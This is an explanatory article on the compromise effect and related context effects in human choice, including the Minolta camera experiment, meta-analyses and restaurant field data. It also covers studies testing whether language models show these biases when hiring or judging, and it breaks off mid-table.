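# Middle-option and compromise effects in language model judgments and AI-risk surveys

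## What it means to favor the middle option

The compromise effect occurs when an option gains choice share because a new, more extreme option makes it the middle one. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted this effect from the idea that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option they can best justify. Most of the early evidence concerns consumer goods. Language models now make similar choices when they recommend products, answer multiple-choice questions or grade the work of other models. Surveys that ask experts about the dangers of AI also use ordered options and scales. Whether researchers find a preference for the middle in these settings depends a good deal on how they define "middle" and measure "favoring".

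### The camera experiment

The standard example comes from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992). They gave students at three US West Coast universities a questionnaire with pictures, descriptions and prices of real products from a retail catalog. One group chose between two 35mm Minolta cameras. A separate group chose among those two and a third, much more expensive model.

| Camera | Price | Share with two cameras (106 people) | Share with three cameras (115 people) |
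|---|---|---|---|
| A: Minolta X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| B: Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| C: Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

In the first group, camera B was the more expensive of two options, and buyers split evenly between it and camera A. The second group could also choose a third, even more expensive camera, which made B the middle option, and more than half chose B. Camera A's share fell by more than half, though camera A was the same.

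Simonson and Tversky had other participants look over five cameras, including these three, before choosing from the pair or the trio, so both groups knew the range on sale. The same pattern appeared, so the two groups were not choosing differently just because one had learned something about the market from the third camera, such as that $240 is a modest price for a good camera.

### Strong and weak forms

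"Compromise effect" can mean either of two claims, and the camera-choice shares support one more strongly than the other. P(B from A, B) is the share of people who choose B when only A and B are available.

The strong form says that B's share rises outright:

P(B from A, B, C) > P(B from A, B)

In the camera example, the middle option's share rose from 0.50 to 0.57 when another option was added. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option should never increase the share of an existing one.

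The weak form says only that B gains on A. Leave aside everyone who chose C, and look at how the remaining people divide:

P(B from A, B, C) / [P(A from A, B, C) + P(B from A, B, C)] > P(B from A, B)

Here the left side is 0.57 / (0.22 + 0.57), or 0.72, and the right side is 0.50. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not change the ratio of choices between the first two. The ratio of B to A rose from 1:1 to about 2.6:1. If it had stayed at 1:1 while 21% chose camera C, A and B would each have had 39.5%.

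Simonson and Tversky tested the weak form and found a 22-point rise in relative share with a standard error of 6.8 points (t = 3.2), so chance is an unlikely explanation. They did not test the 7-point rise in B's outright share, which could easily be noise because the group sizes imply a standard error of nearly 7 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the weak form and barely any for the strong one, although people tend to remember that B took over half the market.

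Simonson had anticipated something like this. A new option close to B should draw some buyers away from B because the two are substitutes, but B's new position in the middle should also attract buyers. It is hard to predict whether B will gain or lose buyers overall, but safer to predict that it will gain relative to A.

In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues complain that the literature often fails to distinguish the two forms, and they work out what each one implies. (A context effect is any change in the preference between two options caused by which other options are present.) Every strong effect is also a weak one, but a weak effect can occur without violating regularity. They also judge the evidence for the weak form to be much more solid. Recent papers still don't always make the distinction clear. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for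 Stochastic Choice* (2026) illustrates the compromise effect with a low, a medium and a high-priced camera and treats it as compatible with regularity, which fits only the weak form. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tests whether language models can predict individual people's choices, defines the effect as an increased preference for the compromise option, which fits either form.

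Choices can also violate independence without being unreasonable. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) describes a well-known case in which a commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus. If a red bus that is otherwise identical is added, the two buses will probably split the bus riders, which changes the ratio of car to blue bus choices. Pooling people with different tastes can also shift the ratio, even if each person ranks the options in a fixed order.

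The camera result is odd because the students' choices shifted in the opposite direction from the one the bus example suggests. By that logic, camera C should hurt B, its nearer neighbor, more than A. If all 21% who bought C had otherwise bought B, then B would have kept 29% against A's 50%, a relative share of 37%. Simonson and Tversky show that, under conditions they consider very plausible, people who simply maximize a fixed value should shift in that direction, with the middle option losing more than the far one.

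B can become the middle option when someone adds a more expensive camera to A and B, or a cheaper one to B and C. The table above covers only the first case. Simonson and Tversky call the effect "compromise" only if B gains in both cases, and "polarization" if it gains in just one. In their study of cassette players, adding a top model to a cheap and a mid-priced player raised the mid-priced one's share relative to the cheap one from 55% to 84%, a bigger jump than for the cameras. But adding the cheap player to the other two raised the mid-priced one's share relative to the top model only from 40% to 53%, which was not statistically significant, and only 9% chose the cheap player when all three were offered. People seem to have moved away from low quality more than toward the middle. Simonson and Tversky again found polarization in favor of quality in a further test with four Minolta cameras,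 including a cheaper compact. The 72% in the camera experiment may therefore partly reflect avoidance of low quality, and a study of language models that adds options only at the expensive end could not separate this from a preference for the middle.

### Two neighboring effects

The attraction effect also involves a third option: an option gains choice share when someone adds an alternative that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) described each product by two attributes. One product beat the added "decoy" on at least one attribute and was no worse on the other, while the rival was worse than the decoy on one attribute. In one comparison, the share choosing a particular car rose from 44% to 66% when the decoy was added. Almost nobody picks the decoy, whereas 21% bought the most expensive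 camera. Because the favored option's share rises, the attraction effect breaks regularity. The effect may depend on descriptions as sparse as these two-attribute ones. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, knew of only five studies that had found it with more realistic materials, two of them from *Choice in Context*, and could not replicate any of the five.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate or score to move toward a number seen earlier, and it can happen without a third option. A grader who has just read that another reviewer gave an essay 9 out of 10 may score it higher than a grader who saw no earlier score. Likewise, an expert who has just seen a 1% estimate may give a lower figure than one who has just seen 30%. Anchoring can move an answer toward the middle of a scale or away from it, depending on where the earlier number lies.

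### Three meanings of "middle"

**Middle in value.** Camera B is in the middle because its price and quality both lie between those of A and C. More generally, Davis-Stober and colleagues define an option as between two others if it lies between them or equals one of them on every attribute, and neither of those two is at least as good as the other on every attribute. The compromise effect concerns only this meaning of "middle".

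An option can also be in the middle because it is listed second of three, whatever it costs. A tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list is called position bias. The second option is usually labeled B, so a preference for it could also reflect label bias, a tendency to choose the letter B itself.

**Middle of a rating scale.** On a scale from 1 to 7, the middle is 4. The points on the scale don't trade off price against quality as competing products do, and a 4 may be an accurate rating of a mediocre product. Central tendency bias is the tendency to rate things near the middle of a scale and avoid its ends, regardless of what they deserve.

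The first two are easy to confuse because shops and experimenters often sort lists by price. Suppose a list shows the three cameras cheapest first, and a chooser goes only by position, picking the middle line if there is one and otherwise tossing a coin. Offered A and B, it splits evenly. Offered A, B and C, it picks B every time. By the measures above, this is a far larger compromise effect than the students showed, in both the strong and weak forms. But if the list is printed as C, A, B, the same chooser picks A, the cheapest camera. Counterbalancing removes this position effect by asking the same question with the options in different orders and averaging the answers. Over all six possible orders of the three cameras, the chooser picks each one exactly twice, so B has no advantage over A. A real preference for the camera in the middle of the price range would still appear in the average.

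### How a language model makes a choice

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, and a separate procedure picks one. Asked to choose camera A, B or C, a model might give the letter A a probability of 0.3, B 0.6 and C 0.1. A researcher can read these probabilities, where the model's provider allows it, or have the model answer many times and count the answers. The two methods can give different results because the picking procedure has a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, camera B gets 60% of the answers. At T = 0.5 it gets 78%, and as T approaches zero it gets all of them. A model's "choice share" is therefore a different kind of quantity from a share of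 115 students. At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the underlying probabilities can switch the answer from always A to always B, which looks like a very large context effect. Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of the final letter then depend on the reasoning written in that run.

The last step of the calculation, which turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, has the same mathematical form as the logit model that economists use for consumer choice. Rieskamp and colleagues explain that the logit model obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives because each option's score does not depend on what else is on offer. A language model need not obey this rule, because it computes the score for "B" from the whole prompt, including the description of camera C. Adding C can therefore change the balance between A and B in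 either direction.

A model's preference for the middle option may come from its initial training or from later tuning. A base model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people, so it may follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions, commonly using human ratings of its answers. If both versions favor the middle camera, the preference probably came from the original text, but if only the tuned version does, the later training is the likelier source.

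### Models as judges

A judging model is a language model used to score or compare answers, a method also called LLM-as-a-judge. Developers use it because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In pairwise judging, the model receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one answer and scores it. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quickly as answers are added (ten answers make 45 pairs), whereas single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judging model changes. Because judging models can favor an answer for its place in the prompt, the researchers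 ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

A preference for the middle would look different in each format. A pointwise judge could cluster its scores around 5 out of 10. A pairwise judge has no middle answer to choose, but it could still call too many ties. The compromise effect requires at least three candidates, one of which falls between the others on qualities such as length and accuracy.

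### Asking experts about AI risk

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities when no record of past cases can supply them. Nobody can count how often advanced AI has led to human extinction, so researchers ask people who build or study AI systems how likely they think it is. The elicitation format is how they request the estimate, whether as a percentage, odds, a date or a choice of scenario. The middle of a percentage scale is 50, and the middle of a list of outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" is a neutral entry. Other surveys have respondents divide 100% among several listed outcomes. Their answers can show partition dependence, the tendency for stated probabilities to move toward an equal split across the listed categories. An equal split is 25% each with four categories and 20% each with five, so splitting one bad outcome into two could raise the total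 for bad outcomes even if nobody had become more worried.

The experts are reporting beliefs, not trading off price against quality, so none of this is the compromise effect from the camera example. The test is much the same, though. Researchers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers, because no outcome yet shows which estimate was right.

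## Why people choose the middle option, and how reliably

A shopper who buys the middle camera might want a choice that is easy to defend, or might dislike making a big sacrifice on either price or quality. The shopper might also take the range on the shelf as a hint about what most people need. Or the preference could be a by-product of how people compare several options over a few seconds. Each explanation implies that the compromise effect should be stronger under some conditions than others, and researchers have tested those conditions without settling on one explanation. The question matters for language models too, because some of the explanations may not apply to them. A model has no money to lose and often doesn't have to justify its choice to anyone, but it is given all the options.

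### Ease of justification

Simonson attributed the effect to people's need to justify their choices. In *Context Effects without a Context*, Chernev (2005) explains that "it's a compromise" works as a reason whatever the listener cares about, which makes the middle option useful when people must justify a choice to someone whose tastes they don't know. If this is right, the effect should grow when people expect others to evaluate their choices, and Simonson found that it did.

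Chernev's own experiment gave a more mixed result. Chernev asked 429 students to choose an MP3 player and a personal digital assistant, and warned some of them that they would have to justify their choices. On ordinary three-option menus, the middle option's raw share of choices was 46% among students who weren't warned and 49% among those who were, a difference well within chance. But Chernev reports that the need to justify did affect the strength of the compromise effect, and that its impact depended on whether the menu included an option with equal ratings on both attributes. Such an option offers a second defensible compromise, so Chernev had expected the need to justify to help the middle option less when an equal-rated option was at the end of the range.

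*The Compromise Effect in Action* (Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher, 2016) cites an experiment by Simonson and Nowlis (2000) in which the compromise effect got weaker when people had to state their reasons, perhaps because they wanted to offer less conventional ones. Expecting an audience and having to state reasons may therefore have opposite effects on how often people choose the middle option.

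### Dislike of large disadvantages

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Simonson and Tversky applied it to comparisons between options. Among three cameras, the most expensive has a large advantage in quality over the cheapest and a large disadvantage in price. The middle camera has only small advantages and disadvantages compared with either of the others. If people give disadvantages more weight, the middle camera should be the most attractive.

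Tversky and Simonson turned this idea into a formula in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993). The value of option x on a menu S is

V(x, S) = Σ bᵢ vᵢ(x) + θ Σ R(x, y)

The sum on the left adds up the value of x on each attribute i, with weights bᵢ that depend on the options the person has seen before. The sum on the right compares x with every other option y on the menu, and θ sets how much these comparisons count. R(x, y) is lower when x's disadvantages against y are large relative to its advantages.

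A simplified example shows how this produces a compromise effect. Suppose three cameras are each one step apart in both quality and price, and R is x's advantages minus twice its disadvantages. With only the cheap and middle cameras on offer, each has one step of advantage and one of disadvantage, so they tie at 1 − 2 = −1. When the top camera is added, the middle one scores −1 against each neighbor, for a total of −2. The cheap one scores −1 against the middle camera and 2 − 4 = −2 against the top one, for a total of −3. The middle camera now has a higher total than the cheap one, though neither camera has changed.

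Loss aversion can be stronger for some attributes than for others, and the middle option may then not be the most popular. Simonson and Tversky found this with binoculars. When people chose between a weak pair at $20 and a powerful pair at $44, 45% took the weak pair. When a mid-range pair at $36 was added, 5% took the weak pair, 24% the mid-range pair and 71% the powerful pair. Each group had only about 40 people, but results were similar for dental insurance and personal computers, and the shift toward high quality was statistically significant in six of seven comparisons. People looking for the most defensible option should have moved to the middle. Simonson and Tversky tentatively suggest that people see quality as the goal of a purchase and price as only the means, so they find the lowest quality less acceptable than the highest price.

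### Learning from the menu

Choosing the middle can also be sensible. A visitor to a foreign restaurant that sells fish by weight, in three sizes, may not know how many grams make a decent meal, but may know that they eat about as much as other people. If the restaurant has set its sizes to suit its customers, the medium is a good guess. If the restaurant then adds a larger size to suit them, the best guess moves up.

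One explanation is that consumers are unsure how much of an attribute they want but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, so they use the menu to infer what others want and what the market offers. Wernerfelt (1995) and Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) proposed this explanation, which Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan summarize in *Extending Compromise Effect Models* (2004). Kamenica (2008) likewise treats the menu as a source of information. In a related model by Ronayne and Brown, people judge an option by its relative position in a market that they infer from the menu. On this view, a buyer can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives without making a mistake, because the third option provides relevant information.

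Researchers can test this explanation by giving people the information in advance, so that they have nothing left to learn from the menu. Simonson and Tversky's participants still favored the middle camera after looking over five models. Guo (2022), in *Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 1,000 people and also found that information about the context did not eliminate the effect. These results suggest that inference is not the whole explanation, but it may still play a part. People who know which cameras exist may not know which ones people like them usually buy, and a shop's choice of three could be a clue.

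The effect also appears when the extreme option is out of stock. In a study from Simonson's 1989 paper, people chose between calculator batteries that traded running time against the risk of corrosion. When only two batteries were listed, 43% of people chose the longer-lasting one. The share was 60% when the list also included a third battery that lasted even longer but was out of stock. This result fits inference, because people can still learn about the market from a battery they can't buy. It fits loss aversion equally well, because they can also compare the other batteries with it.

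### Comparison over time

In decision field theory, preferences build up over time as attention shifts back and forth between attributes such as price and quality. While attending to one attribute, the chooser compares the options on it and adjusts a running preference for each. Context effects, including the preference for the middle option, develop gradually through these comparisons, so they should be smaller under time pressure. If choosing the middle were instead a shortcut for people in a hurry, time pressure should make the effect larger.

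Pettibone (2012) tested the compromise effect at four levels of time pressure in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys in choice*, and the results generally supported decision field theory. Guo found that time limits, task order and having people articulate their preferences all changed the size of the effect. Response time accounted for about half of the total compromise effect. But response time is only a rough proxy for thinking, and a hard choice might both take longer and push people to the middle. The time limits are better evidence because the experimenter imposed them.

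*Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023) presents a related model in which simulated choosers show the compromise effect simply because they spend more time comparing similar options. The middle option is similar to both extremes, so most of those comparisons include it. The model could also explain why rearranging the options on a screen can cancel or even reverse such effects.

If the compromise effect comes from comparing options, it should also appear outside shopping. Trueblood and colleagues' *Not Just for Consumers* (2013) found it in simple perceptual judgments, which involve no personal tastes or prices, and this counts against explanations that apply only to consumer goods. But Crosetto and Gaudeul's *Fast Then Slow*, which also used tasks with an objectively best answer and let people revise their choices, found a significant reverse compromise effect that grew and then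 faded. They regard context effects as short-term heuristics that people can overcome with time and an incentive, which is hard to reconcile with Guo's and Pettibone's findings. More thinking seems to strengthen the effect when people are working out what they like, but may weaken it when they are working out which answer is correct.

### Options with equal ratings

All of these explanations assume that the compromise is the option between the others. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, showed that it can be an option at the end of the range if its attribute scores are equal. Suppose three phones have scores out of 100 for two attributes: 60 and 60, 70 and 50, 80 and 40. The 70/50 phone is in the middle on both attributes, but the 60/60 phone looks like the moderate one because its two scores match.

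Chernev had 360 students choose cordless phones, wines and sunscreens from menus of equally priced options. Each option was rated on two attributes, using the same kind of scale for both, and the options in each menu ranged from strong on one attribute to strong on the other.

| Place of the equal-rated option | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Middle | 21% | 59% | 21% |
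| Other end | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| None on the menu (first set) | 21% | 44% | 35% |
| None on the menu (second set) | 34% | 45% | 21% |

People favored the equal-rated option wherever it appeared on the menu. When no option was equal-rated, adding a third option raised the middle option's relative share by 6 points, an ordinary compromise effect. When the added option was equal-rated and placed at the end, the middle option's relative share fell by 12 points.

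A simpler possible explanation is that people have diminishing returns on each attribute. If a phone's value is the sum of the square roots of its scores, then 60/60 is worth 15.49, 70/50 is worth 15.44 and 80/40 is worth 15.27. Someone with these tastes would choose the 60/60 phone from any menu, without any context effect. Consistent with this, 65% of students chose the equal-rated option even when there were only two options. But Chernev's follow-up asked 281 students which option was the safe or compromise one. When the equal-rated option was at the end, 66% named it and only 20% named the middle option. Some explained that "ratings are identical, no sacrifices made." So people do see equal ratings as a compromise, even if they also like them for other reasons. An experimenter who describes products with scores out of 10 or 100 can therefore create or hide a compromise effect by accident.

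### Why adding up ranks is not enough

Diminishing returns also matter in a more abstract model. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) considers a chooser who ranks the options on each attribute and adds up the ranks, giving more weight to attributes that get more attention. The paper proves that such a chooser can show the attraction effect but can never choose the middle of three options most often.

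The argument takes only a few lines. With three cameras, an option gets 3 points for coming first on an attribute, 2 for coming second and 1 for coming last. Let g be the attention the chooser pays to quality and h the attention to low price, each between 0 and 1. The probabilities of choosing each camera are

top camera: (3g + h) / 12

middle camera: (2g + 2h) / 12

cheapest camera: (g + 3h) / 12

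and whatever is left over is the chance of buying nothing. The middle camera beats the top one only if 2g + 2h is more than 3g + h, which means that h must be larger than g. It beats the cheapest one only if 2g + 2h is more than g + 3h, which means that g must be larger than h. Both can't be true. Another way to see it is that the middle camera's probability is always the exact average of the other two, and an average can't be larger than both of the numbers that go into it. Pooling people who pay attention to different things doesn't help, since the middle camera is at the average for every one of them. No mixture of such choosers could have given the middle camera its 57% in Simonson and Tversky's experiment.

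When a chooser adds up ranks, the middle option can gain relative share without becoming the most popular. With g = 0.8 and h = 0.4, adding the cheapest camera to the other two raises the middle camera's share against the top one from 44% to 46%. But adding the top camera to the cheaper two lowers the middle camera's share against the cheapest from 56% to 55%. Whatever the weights, the middle option can gain against at most one of the other two, so this rule can produce polarization but never a compromise effect in both directions.

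Basu Mallik and colleagues note that a concave transformation of the ranks (one with diminishing returns), such as the square root, would avoid the problem. If both attributes get equal attention, the middle camera scores √2 + √2 = 2.83 and each extreme scores √3 + √1 = 2.73. Compared with ranking second on an attribute, ranking last then lowers a camera's score more than ranking first raises it, which is close to what loss aversion assumes.

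### How large the effect is across experiments

Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha combined 142 experimental observations in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016). They found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, and they call this preference robust. But its strength varied with study design, by up to three times the average effect. The effect tended to be weaker when the options traded price against quality, when the products were nondurable, and when researchers compared choices from two options with choices from three. It tended to be stronger when the options had more attributes, when the attributes weren't expressed as numbers, when the products were practical rather than pleasurable, and when the new option was at the high-quality end.

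An earlier version of the analysis, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), pooled 83 cases from 13 studies. Both the relative and the outright share of the middle option rose on average, but the outright rise was more likely when researchers compared two different trios than when they added an option to a pair. Students and other participants showed no significant difference, and neither sample size nor the distance between the extremes mattered much. The similar results across participants are reassuring, but the effect's heavy dependence on experimenters' choices is a reason for caution.

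The result also depends on how the effect is measured. The 2016 analysis found that outright share, relative share and the proportion of people choosing the middle can give different magnitudes, and sometimes opposite conclusions about what strengthens the effect. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, looked at 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found a robust effect on relative share but only a weak one on outright share. They also note that nearly all the studies arrange their options' attributes in the same way, and that leading models make very different predictions for other arrangements. The effect on relative share is therefore well established only for a fairly narrow set of menus, and the effect on outright share is less certain even there.

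*Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 people, who made objectively more extreme choices when they had more options. A larger menu is likely to have several options near each end, so a person can avoid the most extreme one and still choose something quite extreme.

### Seven years of restaurant bills

Most of this evidence comes from people who said what they would buy. Pinger and colleagues instead used a German restaurant's bills from January 2002 to May 2009, which recorded 88,113 main dishes. The restaurant had 21 menus over that period, each with six categories, such as fish and steaks, that listed dishes from cheapest to most expensive. In nine cases, the only change to a category was one new dish at the top or bottom of the price range. These cases come close to an experiment because the dish that had been at that end of the range no longer was, while the other dishes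 and their prices stayed the same.

That dish's share of its category rose in eight of the nine cases, but only by 1 to 5 percentage points, and two of the rises were statistically significant. Its share relative to the dish at the opposite end also rose in eight cases, by 3 to 31 points, and five of those rises were significant. These diners, who were spending their own money, showed the same split between the strong and weak forms of the effect that the meta-analyses found.

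The effect was larger in categories with few dishes, and larger for fish and steaks than for cheap and familiar food. Across the full menu, being the most expensive dish in a category cut a dish's chance of being chosen by about 20%, roughly as much as raising its price by one euro. Being the cheapest or in the middle made no significant difference. In the nine clean cases, the dish that had been next to the end, and was now closer to the middle, lost about 5 points of share. Diners seem to have avoided the expensive end rather than sought out the middle. People in the laboratory more often avoided the cheap end, and the difference may be because the diners had to pay.

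The effect was clearer in groups than among people eating alone, for whom it was not significant. That would fit the justification account, since people in a group order in front of others. But only 7% of bills had a single main dish, so a real effect among solitary diners would be hard to detect, and groups also discuss their orders, which could contribute to the difference. Another limitation, which matters for models, is that the restaurant printed its dishes in order of price. A dish in the middle of the price range was therefore also in the middle of the list, and we can't tell from the bills which of the two affected diners' choices.

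Field evidence like this is still unusual. In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 assessments of 15 context effects, published over more than 40 years in 30 leading marketing journals. The realism of these assessments has improved but remains low overall, most seriously because participants' choices usually have no economic consequences. Even so, Lang judges that, of the 15 effects, the compromise and attraction effects provide the strongest basis for claims about real purchases.

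### What a fair test of a model needs

A language model's answers to the same questions are also hypothetical, so the laboratory studies are a closer comparison than the restaurant. Tests on models should use unfamiliar products. Pinger and colleagues cite Sheng, Parker and Nakamoto (2005), who found that people who knew a product category well were less likely to choose the compromise, and a model trained on thousands of camera reviews is unlikely to be uncertain about cameras. Its training data may also describe the Minolta experiment. Invented products with plausible attributes avoid both problems, but the model could still reasonably treat the menu as information.

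In a test of the compromise effect, the original two options should be about equally attractive. If a model already picks one of them every time, that option's share can't rise when a third option makes it the middle one. Options with equal ratings on both attributes, such as 7 and 7, are best avoided unless the study is about attribute balance. New options should appear at both ends of the range, and some menus should trade off attributes other than price, since price-quality menus tend to produce smaller effects in people.

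Finally, people should answer the same questions as the model. The compromise effect varies so much between designs that the 22-point shift for the cameras can't serve as a benchmark for other products. If people show no compromise effect on a set of menus, a model that shows none on those menus has not departed from human behavior. The human group should have the same freedom to decline as the model, because Pinger and colleagues report that Dhar and Simonson (2003) found a no-choice option can weaken or even remove the effect. The human group should also be large. Detecting a rise in outright share from 50% to 55% with the usual 80% power takes nearly 1,600 people for each version of the menu, about 14 times as many as saw either set of cameras.

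## The view that models have inherited the human preference

Language models learn from text written by people, and much of it records their choices. Reviewers explain why they passed over the cheapest camera and didn't need the most expensive one. Buying guides list a budget pick, a luxury pick and a mid-priced pick that suits most readers. To predict this text well, a model has to capture the preferences behind it, which may include a preference for the middle. Later tuning on human ratings could strengthen that preference, since raters may like a moderate recommendation that is easy to defend. If a model comes to favor the middle camera in this way, it has inherited the compromise effect from people.

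A model could pick the middle option for many reasons, so a single result that matches human behavior would be weak evidence for this view. The view also predicts that a model will show the other human context effects, that adding a third option in a given position will shift its choices in the same direction as people's, and that the pattern will persist under counterbalancing. There is some evidence for each prediction, though the most direct evidence comes from old models.

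### Four context effects at once

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, report the broadest match between models and humans. They tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects. In the similarity effect, a new option takes more share from an option it closely resembles than from a different one, as a red bus takes more riders from a blue bus than from a car. The repulsion effect is the reverse of attraction: an inferior option lowers the share of the better option it resembles. The models consistently showed all four effects "qualitatively", although the third options that produced each effect differed somewhat from those that produce it in humans. The models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons also depended on the other options, which matters because people mostly ask models for advice rather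 than a decision.

Matching humans on four effects is better evidence than matching them on one, because the effects shift choices in different directions. A model that was simply more likely to choose options resembling the newest one would show the attraction effect but not the similarity effect.

But the work appeared as a one-page conference abstract, which doesn't identify the models, give sample sizes or effect sizes, or say whether the researchers shuffled the options. Readers therefore can't tell whether the compromise effect was large or whether the order of the list caused it. Because attraction and repulsion are opposites, almost any shift caused by an inferior option could count as one or the other. Finding both is informative only if the researchers decided in advance which positions should produce each effect, and the abstract doesn't say whether they did.

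### A recruiter with two or three candidates

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and hire, for example, a nurse. The prompt described two qualifications, clinical decision-making and patient care, as equally important. One candidate, the "target", had 3 years of experience in the first and 6 in the second, or (3, 6). The "competitor" had the reverse, (6, 3). The model had to answer with a single letter.

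The researchers then added a third candidate at (2, 5), who is worse than the target on both qualifications but has more patient care experience than the competitor. This is a standard test of the attraction effect. They repeated it for six jobs, including welder, house cleaner and social psychologist, and tested regularity, the more demanding standard, by measuring how far the target's outright share rose.

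They presented the candidates in all six orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5 they could read the probability of each letter directly. GPT-4 didn't provide these probabilities, so they collected 100 answers for each order. The order had a large effect. GPT-4 often chose the target almost every time in one order and almost never in another. But averaging over the orders makes it hard to mistake a simple position bias for an attraction effect. A model that always picked the same position would choose the target in half of the two-candidate trials and a third of the three-candidate trials, a drop of 17 points. Instead, the target's share rose for every job in both models, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer.

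The evidence on compromise comes from the next step, in which the researchers gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. For the four jobs that measured both qualifications in years, each qualification ranged from 1 to 8 years. Candidates with more than 9 years in total had no work permit, so the model could see them but not properly hire them, much like the out-of-stock battery in Simonson's experiment.

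| Third candidate | First qualification, in order | Second qualification, in order | Who is in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 1, 3, 6 | 8, 6, 3 | Target |
| (4, 5) | 3, 4, 6 | 6, 5, 3 | Third candidate |
| (8, 1) | 3, 6, 8 | 6, 3, 1 | Competitor |

The (1, 8) candidate isn't inferior to either of the others, since all three have 9 years of experience in total. With only two candidates, the target was the one who leaned toward patient care. The (1, 8) candidate leans much further that way, so the target is now in between. Valkanova and Yordanov found that GPT-4 became more likely to choose the target in such cases, with "strong indications" of a compromise effect. GPT-3.5 showed the pattern less clearly. Valkanova and Yordanov also give a similar example for jobs where one qualification is a degree. The target has a PhD and 3 years of experience, and a competitor has a bachelor's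 degree and 6 years. Adding a candidate with a postdoc and 2 years puts the target between the other two.

The simplified loss-aversion rule from the camera example, in which disadvantages count double, makes the same prediction. With two candidates, each is three years ahead on one qualification and three behind on the other, so both score 3 − 6 = −3. Against the (1, 8) candidate, the target is two years ahead and two behind, which adds −2 for a total of −5. The competitor is five ahead and five behind, which adds −5 for a total of −8. The new candidate scores −2 − 5 = −7, so the target now comes first. Researchers developed this rule to explain human shoppers' choices, and the fact that it also predicts GPT-4's choice of nurse is about the strongest case for inheritance.

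A preference for candidates whose two qualifications are nearly equal can't explain why GPT-4 chose the target more often when the (1, 8) candidate was added. The target and the competitor are equally balanced, each with a gap of three years, so a model choosing only on balance would have no reason to move from one to the other. Such a preference would be plausible, since the prompt called for extensive expertise in both qualifications and Chernev found that people also favor equal ratings. Valkanova and Yordanov describe the target in this case as the candidate with the most balanced qualifications, but because the competitor is just as balanced, the case is stronger than their description suggests.

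Their other evidence is less convincing. The target's share fell markedly when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three, for example at (4, 5), and they suggest this candidate acted as the compromise. But a recruiter who gives less weight to each extra point on a qualification would prefer (4, 5) on any menu. The same explanation applies to Chernev's equal-rated phone. Any attractive new candidate would also take some choices from the target, even without a compromise effect.

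The design meets most of the conditions for a fair test. It has no prices, it places the third candidate in every position, and it uses invented candidates, much as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* used new products in its compromise test. But for some jobs the original two candidates were not evenly matched before the third was added, perhaps because the researchers didn't vary the order in which they listed the two qualifications. They also had no human group, and they report the compromise effect only as a pattern of colors on a map, without a separate estimate or significance test. We therefore know the direction of GPT-4's shift, but not whether it is similar in size to the human one.

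Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning to the prompt that explained the attraction effect, gave a worked example and advised how to avoid it, but the average effect did not change significantly. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for the others. They did not test a warning about the compromise effect.

Both models are several generations old, and the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. Neither model could write out any reasoning before answering with a letter. The results show that a language model can have something like a compromise effect, but they are weak evidence about the models people use today.

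### Where in training the effect could begin

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to see what tuning contributes. It tested the attraction effect rather than the compromise effect, using frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, each described by a price and a quality rating. The score is the target's share when an inferior third option is present minus its share when that option is absent, so a positive score means a shift in the human direction. The study tested expensive and cheap targets separately.

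| Model | Version | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 DaVinci-003 | Tuned | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |

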